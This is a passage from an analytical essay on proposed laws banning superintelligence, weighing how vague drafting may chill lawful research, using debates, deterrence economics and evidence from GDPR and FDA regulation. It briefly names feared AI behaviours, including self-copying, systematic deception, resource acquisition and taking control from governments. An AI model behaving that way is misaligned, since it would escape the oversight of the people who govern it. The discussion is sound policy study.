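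The rules on precursors are a bigger problem for the "drafting comes later" reply. They cause most of the uncertainty facing the protein laboratory and the security firm, and they do not appear in the statement. The sponsors added them when they turned a general demand into enforceable law. Although vagueness was reasonable in a petition, the reply does not justify it in a bill.

### Does a ban need a definition?

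Ball's main argument in the debate was that any ban would eventually have to define superintelligence in a statute, and that most workable definitions would cover systems people want. He imagined a system that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, compressed a century of science into a decade, was better at law and programming than any human, and would speed up AI research. He expected something like it by about 2030 and did not think it would be inherently dangerous.

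Under the US bill, that system would almost certainly be illegal, because one of the precursor traits is greatly accelerating AI research. Tegmark might not regard this as a drafting accident. He fears recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design better AI systems without people to slow the process. He could say that the ban had worked, while Ball would see the loss of a beneficial machine. A clearer definition would tell developers whose view the law had adopted, but it would not resolve the disagreement.

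Tegmark surprised Ball by agreeing that a law should not try to define superintelligence. He proposed a regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medicines can go on sale. The process would have four steps:

1. The law names the harms that society will not accept, such as overthrowing the government or helping terrorists to make biological weapons.
2. A company whose system could plausibly cause such harm produces quantitative evidence that the risk is small enough.
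3. Independent experts with no financial stake weigh the evidence against the benefits.
4. The company releases the system only if they approve it.

Tegmark's example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He argued that a law against medicines that cause missing limbs would have been foolish, because the next drug might damage the kidneys instead. He wrongly claimed that thalidomide had more than 100,000 American victims. It affected roughly 10,000 children worldwide, very few of them in the United States, where an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, withheld approval because the evidence of safety did not satisfy her. The true history supports his argument better, because Kelsey kept the drug off the market without a rule about limbs.

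Ball replied that regulators rarely ask anyone to prove a negative. Aviation authorities check specific claims about a plane's parts, such as whether the turbine blades meet a technical standard, rather than demanding proof that it will never crash. A general-purpose AI model has no comparable list of parts and uses, so he thought its regulator would end up with very broad authority. He also argued that licensing locks in old assumptions. The FDA's trials measure average results across large groups of patients, which suits a standard pill better than a treatment designed for one person's cancer.

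A licensing law like the one Tegmark proposes would not have to define superintelligence, but it would still have to specify which developers need a licence. His test, whether "plausible experts" think a system could cause harm, might cover far more companies than a ban on superintelligence would. The FDA, the agency Tegmark wants to copy, also depends on legal definitions to decide which products it reviews. Ball gave the example of a genetically engineered mouth bacterium that he said a company could sell without consulting the FDA because it counted as a probiotic.

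His plan would still be better for a nervous developer in one respect, because failing a review is less frightening than being prosecuted. Ball would also have been easier to persuade. He said he might support requiring AI companies to give specific, tested guarantees, and that he would not have had the same "visceral negative reaction" to a statement that asked for them. More specific wording might therefore have won over at least one influential reader.

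Shapira thinks Ball's and Tegmark's policies follow from their estimates of catastrophe. Ball put the chance of AI taking control and killing large numbers of people at around 0.01%, while Tegmark put the chance of losing control without regulation at over 90%. That gap explains why Tegmark would tolerate more lost research than Ball would. It doesn't settle how to define superintelligence, because someone who accepts Tegmark's figure would still have to tell companies which systems they may build.

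### One sentence, several bans

The signatories' comments suggest that they support different policies. Bengio wants to work out how to "safely advance toward superintelligence". Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, calls building it "immoral" and "completely unnecessary", according to Hardin. The word "until" allows both of them to sign, but they would disagree once someone credibly claimed to have made superintelligence safe. The condition also troubled Ball, who said in his reply to Alexander that he would have stayed silent about a call never to build superintelligence. Researchers may need to build at least large parts of a system to find out whether it is safe, and a ban would prevent this unless the government gave some favoured group a monopoly. Kokotajlo had assumed that the condition was there to win over people like Ball.

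Campaigners sometimes count support for one demand as support for another. In the institute's poll, only 5% of Americans supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark used that figure to claim that 95% "don't want a race to superintelligence". But the 95% includes everyone who did not choose the status quo, some of whom might want only modest regulation.

Something similar happened in Britain, where Lord Clement-Jones told the House of Lords in January 2026 that more than 100 parliamentarians backed ControlAI's campaign. He said its proposals included a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence (Hansard, 2026), but the text those parliamentarians support contains only a call for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". In the same debate, Baroness Foster called for a prohibition, while Lord Hunt, who had asked about a moratorium, urged safeguards so that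 development would proceed safely. Baroness Neville-Jones wanted a moratorium but thought it impossible while Trump was president, so she proposed requiring companies to report on their work and undergo audits.

The campaign kept substantial support after it published a detailed bill, as the appeal from more than 70 MPs and peers showed. But the movement's drafters disagree about what a ban should include. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti writes that merely slowing AI down "would do nothing" about the threat. ControlAI, which he runs, has circulated a draft to congressional offices that would prohibit superintelligence while letting other AI development continue. Sanders and Casar's bill would also pause advanced AI. Miotti still welcomes it as a sign of momentum, so the disagreement has not become an open split.

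Ball expected a broad coalition to produce a broad law. He argued that supporters who worry about jobs would want job losses to count as a harm, and that a regulator that answered to them might block a useful model that posed no danger of taking over the world. Tegmark agreed that this could happen and suggested starting with a single requirement, a convincing case that the system would not overthrow the US government. So far the bills do not match Ball's prediction about jobs. None of the reported precursor traits in the US bill concerns employment, and neither do the four skills in the British draft. A new US department could still add conditions about employment when it writes its rules.

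### Who supplies the definition?

A vague demand lets whoever drafts a law first decide what it means. In March 2026, Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Senate, which would stop the construction of new AI data centres until Congress passes protections against the dangers of AI. His office's draft quotes the superintelligence statement among its reasons. Bannon might not mind, since Axios reports that he and Sanders both oppose data centres. But another signatory who wanted more computers for medical research has lent support to a measure that could make them scarcer.

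Some people who favour a ban therefore want the AI safety community to write the definition. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, warned that if safety researchers did not define the target, policymakers would choose whatever was easiest to measure, probably training compute. The post's author, a lawyer who works on AI safety, accepts that loose talk of a ban helps get attention. She objects to putting it into law, mainly because company lawyers would find ways around it. She worries that a vague ban would restrict too little, while people concerned about chilling effects worry that it would restrict too much, but both want clear limits.

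She takes nuclear arms control as her model, with figures such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or missiles that carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. These figures are less like bans than she suggests, since inspectors use the plutonium figure to decide how closely to watch a country's plutonium and the missile figure comes from a voluntary export arrangement, but both give officials something to measure. For AI, she suggests thresholds for what a system can do, such as copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale or deceive people systematically.

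A year later, both bills partly followed the approach she had described. The US sponsors used training compute to define the pause, as she had predicted. The drafters also chose some of the same dangers she had: both bills restrict deception, and the British draft restricts the ability to acquire resources. But neither bill provides a way to measure these dangers. A developer can weigh 8 kilograms of plutonium, but can't tell from either bill how much deception a model must be capable of before it becomes illegal.

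## Why would an unclear ban deter people who are not breaking it?

Under a vague ban, a developer has to decide whether to build a model without knowing how capable the law allows it to be. Economists and lawyers have studied similar choices for decades, mostly in accident law and business regulation, and found that an unclear law can lead careful people to give up harmless work while deterring others too little.

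### The basic model

The best-known account comes from Craswell and Calfee (1984), in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards*, who returned to the subject in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). Between the two articles, Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, set out the mathematics in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission. One of their examples is a railway whose trains throw sparks that may set fire to neighbouring fields. The railway earns more if it runs more trains or spends less on catching sparks. The law requires reasonable care, but the railway will learn what "reasonable" means only when a court judges what it did. Its expected profit is:

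P(x) = B(x) − F(x) × L(x)

Here x is how far the railway takes the risky activity, and B(x) is what it gains by doing so. F(x) is the chance that a court will set the legal limit below x and hold the railway liable. L(x) is the harm to the farmers, which the railway must pay for if it is held liable. For an AI company, x might be how well its tool can find weaknesses in software.

Uncertainty has two opposing effects on the railway's incentives. The first is that the railway may escape liability, so it expects to pay for only part of the harm it causes and has too little reason to be careful. Suppose an activity earns a company £60 million and does £100 million of harm, and a court is 40% likely to hold the company liable. The company expects to pay £40 million, so it goes ahead, even though society as a whole loses £40 million.

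But a company that holds back a little also improves its chance of paying nothing at all. This can be worth far more to the company than the small reduction in harm is worth to anyone else, and the company may then become more careful than it should be. Calfee and Craswell compare the two effects at x*, the level of activity that is best for society as a whole:

[1 − F(x*)] × L′(x*) − F′(x*) × L(x*)

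A prime mark denotes the rate at which a quantity rises as x rises. The part before the minus sign measures the effect of possible escape, and the part after it measures the gain from holding back. Companies take too much risk if the total is positive and too little if it is negative.

A criminal fine need not match the harm done. Calfee and Craswell also consider a fixed fine, K, that every offender pays. The test then becomes L′(x*) − K × F′(x*), which is easier to apply. Suppose a software company could cut its chance of a £100 million fine by one percentage point by removing a feature. Removing it saves the company £1 million in expected fines, so the company has a reason to give up as much as £1 million of profit to do so, even if the feature does only £200,000 of expected harm. A fine of £20 million would have given it the right incentive.

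Companies are most likely to be too cautious when the penalty for a slight breach is heavy and backing off a little makes liability much less likely. They take too much risk when they will probably escape liability whatever they do, or when the harm rises steeply but the fine does not. Calfee and Craswell show that companies can be too cautious even if judges are equally likely to set the limit too strictly or too leniently.

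A single vague ban could easily deter harmless work too much and superintelligence development too little. Predicting the shapes of natural proteins, for example, does no harm, so a laboratory that cuts back on it loses useful results without protecting anyone. But each step towards building superintelligence may add more expected harm than any fine could match, so the threat of a fine may not deter a developer enough.

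Calfee and Craswell found that the usual argument for raising penalties when offenders are hard to catch often fails if the legal limit is uncertain. Under that argument, if only one in ten offenders is caught, the fine should be ten times the harm. They found that with an uncertain limit, the best penalty may even be smaller than the harm. Heavy penalties in a vague ban would frighten secretive developers more, but they would also frighten everyone who was unsure about the limit.

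ControlAI's draft UK bill gives developers a reason to do more than the law requires. Under section 8(4), a court deciding whether somebody was reckless must consider any precautions they took beyond the prescribed ones. Extra precautions could therefore reduce the chance of conviction, so a nervous developer might keep adding them even when they no longer made anyone safer.

### A £2 million project

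Often a company is only deciding whether to go ahead with a project, so it compares the project's value with the chance of liability multiplied by the penalty.

Under the UK bill, a company with a worldwide turnover of £1 billion could be fined up to £100 million. Suppose it has a project that would make £2 million in profit, and its lawyers see a 3% chance that a court would find an offence. At the maximum fine, the expected loss is £3 million, so the company drops the project. At a 1% chance the expected loss is £1 million, and the company continues. The break-even point is 2%. Few lawyers could tell a client whether the risk under an untested statute was 1% or 3%, though the company's decision depends on it.

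The example uses the maximum fine, and the actual fine would probably be lower. The court would have to consider the offender's role, cooperation and efforts to limit the risk. If the company expected a fine of £20 million, it would accept any chance of liability below 10%. But it could also lose the model and its research data, and the court could add a fine of up to about £137,000 for each day the offence continued.

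The same arithmetic is reassuring for work far from the legal limit. If a university faces the same maximum fine, and there is a one in 10,000 chance that a court would misread the Act and convict its protein laboratory, the expected loss is £10,000, which should not stop a project worth £2 million. Critics who expect a ban to deter such laboratories need to show that the real chance of conviction is higher, that people would overestimate it, or that something besides the fine would deter the laboratories.

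### What prison adds

A company can treat a fine as a business cost and cover it with profit from other projects. An insurer might pay the legal fees of a manager who approved a project, but she would have to serve any prison sentence herself. The UK draft treats anyone "wholly or partly responsible" for a company's offence as having committed it too, unless they can establish the bill's defence for individuals.

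Suppose the manager of the £2 million project would earn a £20,000 bonus if it succeeded, and considers prison as bad as losing £5 million. To her, a 1% chance of prison is as bad as losing £50,000, which is more than her bonus, so she refuses to approve the project. With a 1% chance of a fine, the company would have expected to gain £1 million. Shareholders could offer her a larger bonus, but a board that pays people extra to risk prison would look bad in court.

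Her personal risk may be well below 1%, because prosecutors would have to prove intention or recklessness. But most people dislike a small chance of disaster more than the average loss would suggest, and Calfee and Craswell show that this risk aversion makes over-caution more likely. Over-caution can also occur without risk aversion, since their main results assume that companies care only about average outcomes.

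The manager may also know more than she can prove. *The wrong kind of information* (Kuvalekar, 2023) studies people who decide on a risky project using some evidence that a court could check later and some that it could not. An engineer's feel for how a model will behave, based on years of work with similar ones, is evidence of the second kind. If the project goes wrong, that feel will not help in court, so fear of punishment discourages people from relying on it. The paper finds that improving the evidence a court can check may even make decisions worse overall, so more paperwork would not necessarily solve the problem.

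### Why investors wait

An investor may hold back without expecting any punishment. It is enough that the law might close the project after the money has gone.

Suppose a project costs 100 and there is a 30% chance that the ban covers it. If the ban doesn't cover it, the investor gets back 130. If it does, the project stops and the investor recovers 40 by selling what is left. Investing now returns 103 on average (70% of 130 plus 30% of 40), for an average profit of 3.

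Now suppose a court or regulator will settle the question in a year. The investor could wait and spend the 100 only if the answer is favourable, which gives a 70% chance of a profit of 30. The average profit is 21, or about 19 in today's money at a discount rate of 10% a year. Waiting is worth six times as much as investing now, even though investing now would make a profit on average.

Bernanke (1980, final version 1983), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, generalized this into a rule that an investor should commit money to an irreversible project only if the cost of delay exceeds the chance of discovering a mistake multiplied by the size of the mistake. In the example, the investor has a 30% chance of losing 60, so waiting avoids an expected loss of 18. The delay costs only about 2, because the likely profit of 21 arrives a year later. Even an investor who enjoyed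 gambling would wait, because the rule doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

Even a small legal doubt can have this effect. With the same costs and returns, investing now is profitable on average if the chance that the ban covers the project is below 33%, but waiting is better once that chance rises above about 4%. Between those two figures, investors would postpone projects that they would have funded immediately if they had not expected the legal question to be settled.

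Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the theory in their textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In one of their standard cases, a project must be worth about twice its cost to justify starting immediately. The usual rule, to invest whenever the expected return exceeds the cost, ignores the value of the option to wait, which the investor loses by starting.

Bernanke's example was an oil crisis in which energy exporters form a cartel and nobody in the importing countries knows how long it will last. Manufacturers could buy machines that use a lot of energy or machines that save it, and either looks better than holding cash. But they can't convert one kind into the other, so they buy neither until they know more, and investment collapses. An AI company might similarly hesitate between a general-purpose agent and a narrower product that a ban would clearly permit.

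Waiting makes sense only if the investor can't recover most of the money. Computer chips keep much of their value because an owner can use them for something else, but money spent on an abandoned training run is gone. The return on a covered project must also be low enough. In the example, if that return were 94 or more instead of 40, investing at once would be better.

Waiting also makes sense only if the opportunity will still be there later. If a rival took most of the market during the year and cut the return from 130 to below about 105, the investor would do better to start now. Companies racing each other to build the most powerful models are in roughly that position. A university group or a firm with a specialised medical product may have no such rival, so it can wait.

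Finally, Bernanke points out that uncertainty affects an investor's decision only if it will lift soon, because otherwise the investor would learn nothing by waiting. A bill that might pass next year, or regulations that a minister has promised but not written, therefore give people a reason to postpone lawful projects. An authority that answered questions quickly could shorten the delay. If a statute stayed vague for good, investors would stop waiting and go back to weighing the chance of liability against the profit.

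### When is lost work an acceptable price?

Every law that punishes serious harm probably deters some innocent people, so a chilling effect alone does not show that a law is wrong. In *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978), the American legal scholar Frederick Schauer gave the classic account of how to judge whether the effect is tolerable. A court may mistakenly punish speech that the US Constitution protects, or excuse speech that it doesn't, and people know this when they decide what to say. Schauer argued that punishing protected speech is the worse mistake, so the law should accept more mistakes of the other kind to avoid it.

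A politician who sues an American newspaper for libel must prove that the newspaper knew a damaging statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. This rule lets some false stories go unpunished, but it gives editors less reason to hold back true ones. People who silence themselves rarely appear in court. Karst (1986), in *Chilling Effect*, explains that American judges have therefore let a speaker on trial stand in for others who were too frightened to speak. A court would have just as much trouble noticing a laboratory that quietly drops a project.

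Supporters of a ban can use Schauer's method to reach the opposite result. If superintelligence could kill everyone, wrongly permitting it would be far worse than wrongly stopping a research project, which somebody could restart later. On that view, the law should prohibit too much rather than too little, even if some useful work is lost.

This is a good argument for a ban but a weaker one for a vague ban. Frightening researchers is worthwhile only if it stops something dangerous, and frightening those in a protein laboratory does not make superintelligence less likely. The relevant comparison is between a vague ban and the clearest one legislators could realistically pass.

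In his debate with Tegmark, Ball put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01%. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people, that would amount to 800,000 deaths on average, so a ban that removed the risk could justify a great deal of lost research. But suppose a clear ban would remove 90% of the risk and a vague one 95%. The vagueness would then save 40,000 lives on average, which its supporters would have to weigh against the patients who died because researchers had abandoned lawful medical projects. With Tegmark's estimate of over 90%, almost any improvement in the ban's effectiveness would outweigh the lost work. If unclear wording made developers harder to convict, however, the vague ban might remove less of the risk than the clear one, and the research would have been lost without any gain in safety.

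### Who would give up first?

The theory suggests that an unclear ban would most strongly deter people who gain little from their own work and are easy to catch. Academic researchers are a good example, since most of the benefit of their discoveries goes to other people. They also publish their methods and report to a funder, which makes it easier for prosecutors to find a possible offence. The basic formula leaves out benefits to outsiders, so it understates what society loses when such researchers stop.

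Small companies are vulnerable because the UK bill's maximum fine is never less than £18 million. That is 18 years of sales for a start-up with a turnover of £1 million, compared with about five weeks for a large company. Limited liability offers some protection, since a bankrupt company can't pay more than it has, but the founder probably approved the project herself and could still go to prison.

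Large companies with small AI projects might be surprisingly cautious too. A supermarket chain with a turnover of £10 billion faces a maximum fine of £1 billion, so it would drop a project expected to make £2 million in profit if there were a 0.2% chance of the full fine. A software company a tenth of its size would accept ten times that risk for the same profit. Because the bill bases the fine on all of a company's sales, it could push AI work out of ordinary businesses and towards specialists.

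Vagueness is least likely to deter people who expect to make a fortune or avoid detection. Karst contrasts editors, who play safe when in doubt, with advertisers, whose profits make them harder to discourage. An AI company with a turnover of £30 billion that believed superintelligence would be worth £1 trillion would not be deterred even if it were sure to be fined £3 billion. To stop it, the government would have to rely on prison, seizure of the model or an order to shut the project down. A developer could also move abroad, because the UK offences do not cover work done wholly outside the country.

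Large companies nevertheless complain loudly about unclear law. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, explain why sophisticated corporations will even accept less favourable rules in exchange for clarity. Greater uncertainty reduces a company's expected profit by making a penalty more likely, but a company that complies by a wide margin gets no reward. Yet the same company may barely change its behaviour, becoming either slightly more careful or slightly less. A company's complaint is therefore good evidence that vagueness costs it money, but much weaker evidence that it would abandon a project.

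Good legal advice widens the gap between large and small developers, because companies that can pay for it may move closer to the legal limit while others stay well back. *Probabilistic Compliance*, an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, argues that the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time. It also concludes that people tend to comply more when the law is less uncertain, so sponsors of a ban also have a reason to want clear wording.

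All these predictions assume that people can estimate their chance of liability and compare it with a gain. A new law would have no past cases to base an estimate on, and a funding committee might simply refuse anything its lawyers called risky. Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, criticises theories based on fear of punishment and proposes that people who are unsure what is acceptable conform to what others seem to expect. If he is right, researchers might drop a lawful project because respected colleagues had dropped theirs, even if they all thought prosecution very unlikely.

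## How has regulatory uncertainty affected technology investment and products?

Companies that depend on government tend to invest less when policy becomes harder to predict, and start-ups in the European Union (EU) raised less money after a loosely worded privacy law took effect there in 2018. Most of the research cannot separate the effect of the rules themselves from the effect of investors' uncertainty about what the rules meant. Better drafting of a superintelligence ban would reduce only the uncertainty, so evidence that rules deter investment could easily be mistaken for evidence that vague wording does.

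### Uncertainty across the economy

The standard measure of policy uncertainty, introduced in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (Baker, Bloom and Davis, 2016), tracks the monthly share of articles in ten leading US newspapers that mention the economy, uncertainty and a policy term such as "regulation" or "Congress". To check the method, students read 12,000 articles and judged whether each one was about policy uncertainty. An index built from their judgements moved closely with the automated one.

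The researchers then studied about 21,600 listed American companies between 1985 and 2012. They expected companies that sell mostly to the government, such as missile makers, to react more strongly to political uncertainty than companies with few government customers. The index more than doubled between 2006 and 2012. Their estimates imply that a rise of that size cut the quarterly investment rate of a company that sells a quarter of its output to the federal government by 0.68 percentage points, about a sixth of the typical rate. Sales at these companies did not fall significantly, so lost customers probably don't explain the whole drop in investment.

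One result is more relevant to an unclear ban. When newspapers wrote more about uncertainty over health care policy or financial regulation, companies in those industries invested less, although their hiring did not change significantly.

The figures for the whole economy are larger but harder to interpret, because governments often change policy in response to economic trouble. A rise in the index similar to the one after the 2008 financial crisis tended to precede a fall of about 6% in US investment. When the researchers took consumer confidence into account, the estimated effect on industrial production shrank by a third to a half. They do not claim to have proved that uncertainty caused the falls.

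Gulen and Ion (2016), in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment*, also found that companies invest less when policy uncertainty is high. The relationship was stronger among companies whose investments are hard to reverse, as the theory of waiting predicts. A recession could produce part of this pattern, because companies with expensive factories often suffer most in a downturn. Their measure of uncertainty is also very broad. It counts tax provisions that are about to expire as well as newspaper articles, according to the University of Arizona (2017), where Ion works.

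This breadth is the main weakness of both studies as evidence about a ban. A defence company that doesn't know whether the government will buy its missiles faces a different problem from a laboratory that doesn't know whether its model is legal.

### Medical devices and published guidance

Companies need FDA approval before selling a new high-risk medical device in the United States. Ariel Stern, an economist at Harvard Business School, studied 847 approvals between 1977 and 2007, covering 249 categories of device, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015). In the published version, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), she found that the first company in a new category spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in the approval process than later companies. She estimated that this delay added at least 7% to the cost of bringing a device to market.

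Stern found that approval times had little to do with how new a technology was. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* gives her example of the implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms. The FDA first approved one in 1983. From 1998 it put some modified versions into a new category, and these also took longer to approve, although the agency had been evaluating defibrillators for 15 years. Stern concluded that companies did not know what evidence to submit and that the FDA did not know how to assess it.

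The FDA sometimes publishes guidance on what an application for a particular device should contain. Stern examined nine device types and found that approval times for later entrants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months, after the guidance appeared (Smith School of Business, *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*). Among the four types for which FDAnews gives figures, the reduction ranged from 2.8 months for heart valves to 6.6 months for drug-releasing stents.

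This is the best available evidence on how much it hurts companies not to know what a regulator wants, because guidance can make the requirements clearer without making them easier to meet. But the FDA chose when to publish its guidance, and it may have waited until its reviewers had seen several similar devices, in which case approvals would have become faster anyway. Stern's sample also includes only devices that the FDA approved, so she could measure delay, which gives companies a reason to abandon projects, but not how many companies abandoned them.

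She found that small companies short of money made up a smaller share of first entrants than of later ones, by 25% to 52%, according to the Smith School of Business. They may have been avoiding the longer wait, but they may also have lacked the money to develop a new kind of device, which clearer guidance would not have changed.

Rules can deter innovation even when everyone understands them. Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied cases where the FDA relaxed requirements for some types of device but not others. Companies then produced more and better new technology in the types with lighter rules, and the increase was largest among small and inexperienced firms. A clear ban could therefore still deter medical research if it required expensive tests or approvals.

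Researchers in Europe have struggled even to show that slow approval of medical devices reduces innovation. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review of the EU's device rules, notes that until recently the evidence came mostly from manufacturers' reports about themselves. It describes two studies from 2026 as an improvement, but one is a mathematical model and the other is another survey of manufacturers.

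### Apps after the EU's privacy law

The EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016 and began enforcing it in May 2018. Companies that break it can face fines of up to €20 million or 4% of their annual revenue, whichever is larger. Much of the law consists of broad principles, such as protecting data "by design and default". A small company could find it hard to tell whether it needed each user's consent or could rely on its "legitimate interest" in using the data.

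*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that became popular fell almost as sharply, so some of the missing apps would have been valuable. The paper estimates, using an economic model of the market, that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps.

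These figures are the most dramatic in the literature and the most disputed. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) pointed out that Google was removing old and low-quality apps at the same time. Google had announced in December 2017 that apps would soon have to meet newer technical requirements. The Play Store lost 116,654 apps on one day in late March 2018, eight weeks before GDPR took effect. Apple's App Store also had to comply with GDPR but had no comparable drop. The Oxford researchers accept that GDPR may have made some apps unviable, but they think the study mostly measured Google's removals.

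Their criticism seriously weakens the claim that GDPR removed a third of all apps, but the comparison with Apple is not decisive. Apple charges developers $99 a year, while Google charges $25 once, so abandoned apps had been piling up in Google's store for a decade. GDPR might have led developers to withdraw many neglected apps from Google's store but few from Apple's. Without Google's records, nobody can tell how many of the lost apps Google deleted and how many developers withdrew.

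A survey in the same study avoids this problem. In October 2019, the researchers asked 650 German app developers about GDPR. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had developed an app but decided not to launch it. Developers found compliance difficult for several reasons: 85% mentioned administrative burdens, 48% mentioned extra costs, and 36% said they did not know the details of the regulation. One developer had withdrawn several small apps partly because the legal situation was "uncertain as well as non-transparent".

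That developer's decision looks like a chilling effect, since the apps may have been legal. Judging by the percentages, however, paperwork seems to have troubled far more developers than confusion did. Some developers who lacked knowledge of the rules may simply not have read them, so clearer wording would not have helped. The survey also missed developers who had already left the business, and they may have been the most frightened.

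### Venture capital after the privacy law

Venture capitalists often wait years for a return, so an unclear law should worry them. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared investment in EU and American start-ups before and after GDPR, using data from January 2014 to April 2019. After the law took effect, the number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States, according to the paper's publisher, INFORMS (2021). The fall was about 30% for companies less than three years old and about 31% for those that relied heavily on data.

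Comparing the EU with the United States could exaggerate the damage. Suppose each has 100 deals a month and investors move ten of them from the EU to the United States. The EU now has 90 and the United States 110, so the EU appears to have lost 18% relative to the United States when it has lost only 10%. The researchers also compared EU start-ups with those in the rest of the world and found a similar fall, which makes such an exaggeration less likely. Their data cover less than a year of enforcement, and some effects were weaker in the second six months than in the first.

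Uncertainty alone does not easily explain the timing. Investors could read GDPR's final text from April 2016, and for two years they had reason to wait and see how companies would comply. Yet the overall effect in those two years was much smaller than after enforcement began, although deals with consumer businesses had already fallen noticeably. Perhaps investors cared mainly about enforcement. Or perhaps few of them were thinking about the law until it took effect, since Janßen and colleagues found that Google searches for it jumped only in that quarter.

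*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) offers a better way to separate the effect of the rules from the effect of uncertainty, because it compares American and EU investors in EU start-ups between 2014 and 2019. The number of deals led by American investors fell by 20.63%. Deals by EU investors fell by 12.98%, a change too small to rule out chance. A start-up's compliance costs are the same wherever its investors live, so those costs alone should not make Americans pull back more than EU investors. But a distant investor may find it harder to judge whether the start-up is complying with the law.

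If the difficulty of understanding the law from abroad explains the whole gap between the two groups, it accounts for over a third of the pullback by American investors. This estimate is rough. EU investors were also unsure about GDPR, which would make the true share higher, while Americans could easily find other start-ups at home, which would make it lower. The study is a working paper that has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors, Wagman and Jia, acknowledge support from the group Data Catalyst.

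Investors also adapted to the uncertainty by working together. The probability that American and EU investors would jointly fund a start-up rose by about 37% after GDPR took effect, mainly because Americans joined deals led by a European investor. The European investor's knowledge of local law could reassure American partners.

### Early experience with AI laws

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, but its duties take effect in stages. The EU has postponed those for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so it is too early to measure their effect on investment. The postponement could help developers by delaying compliance costs, or harm them by prolonging their uncertainty about what compliance will involve.

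Companies have withheld AI products from Europe and blamed unclear law. In June 2024, Apple said that it would hold back its main package of AI features from EU customers because of uncertainty about the Digital Markets Act, a competition law separate from the AI Act. A month later, Meta said that it would not release its next model that handles both text and images in the EU, because it found European regulation unpredictable. Apple brought its features to European iPhones in the spring of 2025, about five months after their American launch. These delays were real, but both companies were in dispute with European regulators and had an interest in making the law look harmful.

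The best-known predictions about an American AI law concern SB 1047, a California bill that never took effect. State senator Scott Wiener proposed it in 2024 to cover AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and build in a way to shut the models down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, expected it to damage university research and open-source software, whose code anyone can reuse.

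Some opponents also warned that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee how people might misuse a model. Wiener replied that developers risked criminal charges only for lying to the state, and he later removed that provision. The opponents' warning could have frightened developers with a rule that was not in the bill, so anyone assessing chilling effects has reason to be careful with campaign claims from either side.

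Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, so nobody found out whether these predictions were right. A year later he signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener, which took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Violations carry fines of up to $1 million each.

The AI industry has stayed in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still have their headquarters. This is evidence against the claim that any state law on advanced AI would drive the industry away, but it is much weaker evidence about the likely effects of SB 1047. The later law dropped the shutdown requirement and the special liability for catastrophic harm, which were among the provisions that opponents disliked most. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above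 $500 million, so a university or a start-up has little reason to fear it. Its effects therefore cannot show what a severe law with a vague size limit would do.

### Record spending in 2026

AI spending reached a record in 2026, the same year as the two bills. But investors can see that neither bill is likely to pass soon, so the record doesn't prove that they are hard to frighten.

In the earlier example of a project that costs 100, a 30% chance that the ban covered it was enough to make waiting the better choice. An investor might see a risk that high once a vague ban has passed. When the chance that a ban will pass and cover the project is only 1%, the average return is 129.1, and the investor has no reason to delay. The same investors could therefore spend record sums while a ban is unlikely and hold back once one has passed.

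Total spending is also a poor measure of the work that critics are worried about. A few large companies account for much of it, and they are among the developers least likely to give up because a law is unclear. If they spent £500 billion a year while universities and small companies spent £5 billion, fear could halve the smaller group's work and reduce the total by only about 0.5%. Growth of 0.5% at the large companies would hide the loss. A threatened ban might even raise spending, if a company hurried to finish training a model before the law took effect.

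To detect a reaction to the September bills, economists would have to compare companies with different amounts to lose. They could check whether shares in companies that depend on advanced models fell relative to those of other technology companies on days when the bills became more likely to pass. The US bill was announced on 3 September, the same day OpenAI released Astra, so share prices that day would have reflected both pieces of news. The bills have also been public for only three months, whereas the GDPR researchers had about a year of deals to study after enforcement began.

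The effect of a possible ban is also hard to isolate using the November election. Democratic control of Congress may have made a ban slightly more likely, but it also changed what investors expected on taxes, trade and health care. Baker and colleagues cite Julio and Yook (2012), who found that investment tends to fall around national elections. A dip in AI investment in late 2026 would therefore not show that anyone was worried about Sanders's bill. Heavy news coverage of the bill would not show this either. Newspapers published more than 8,000 articles about the US government shutdowns of 1995 and 1996, but only about 1% of them mentioned both the economy and uncertainty.

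### From privacy fines to prison sentences

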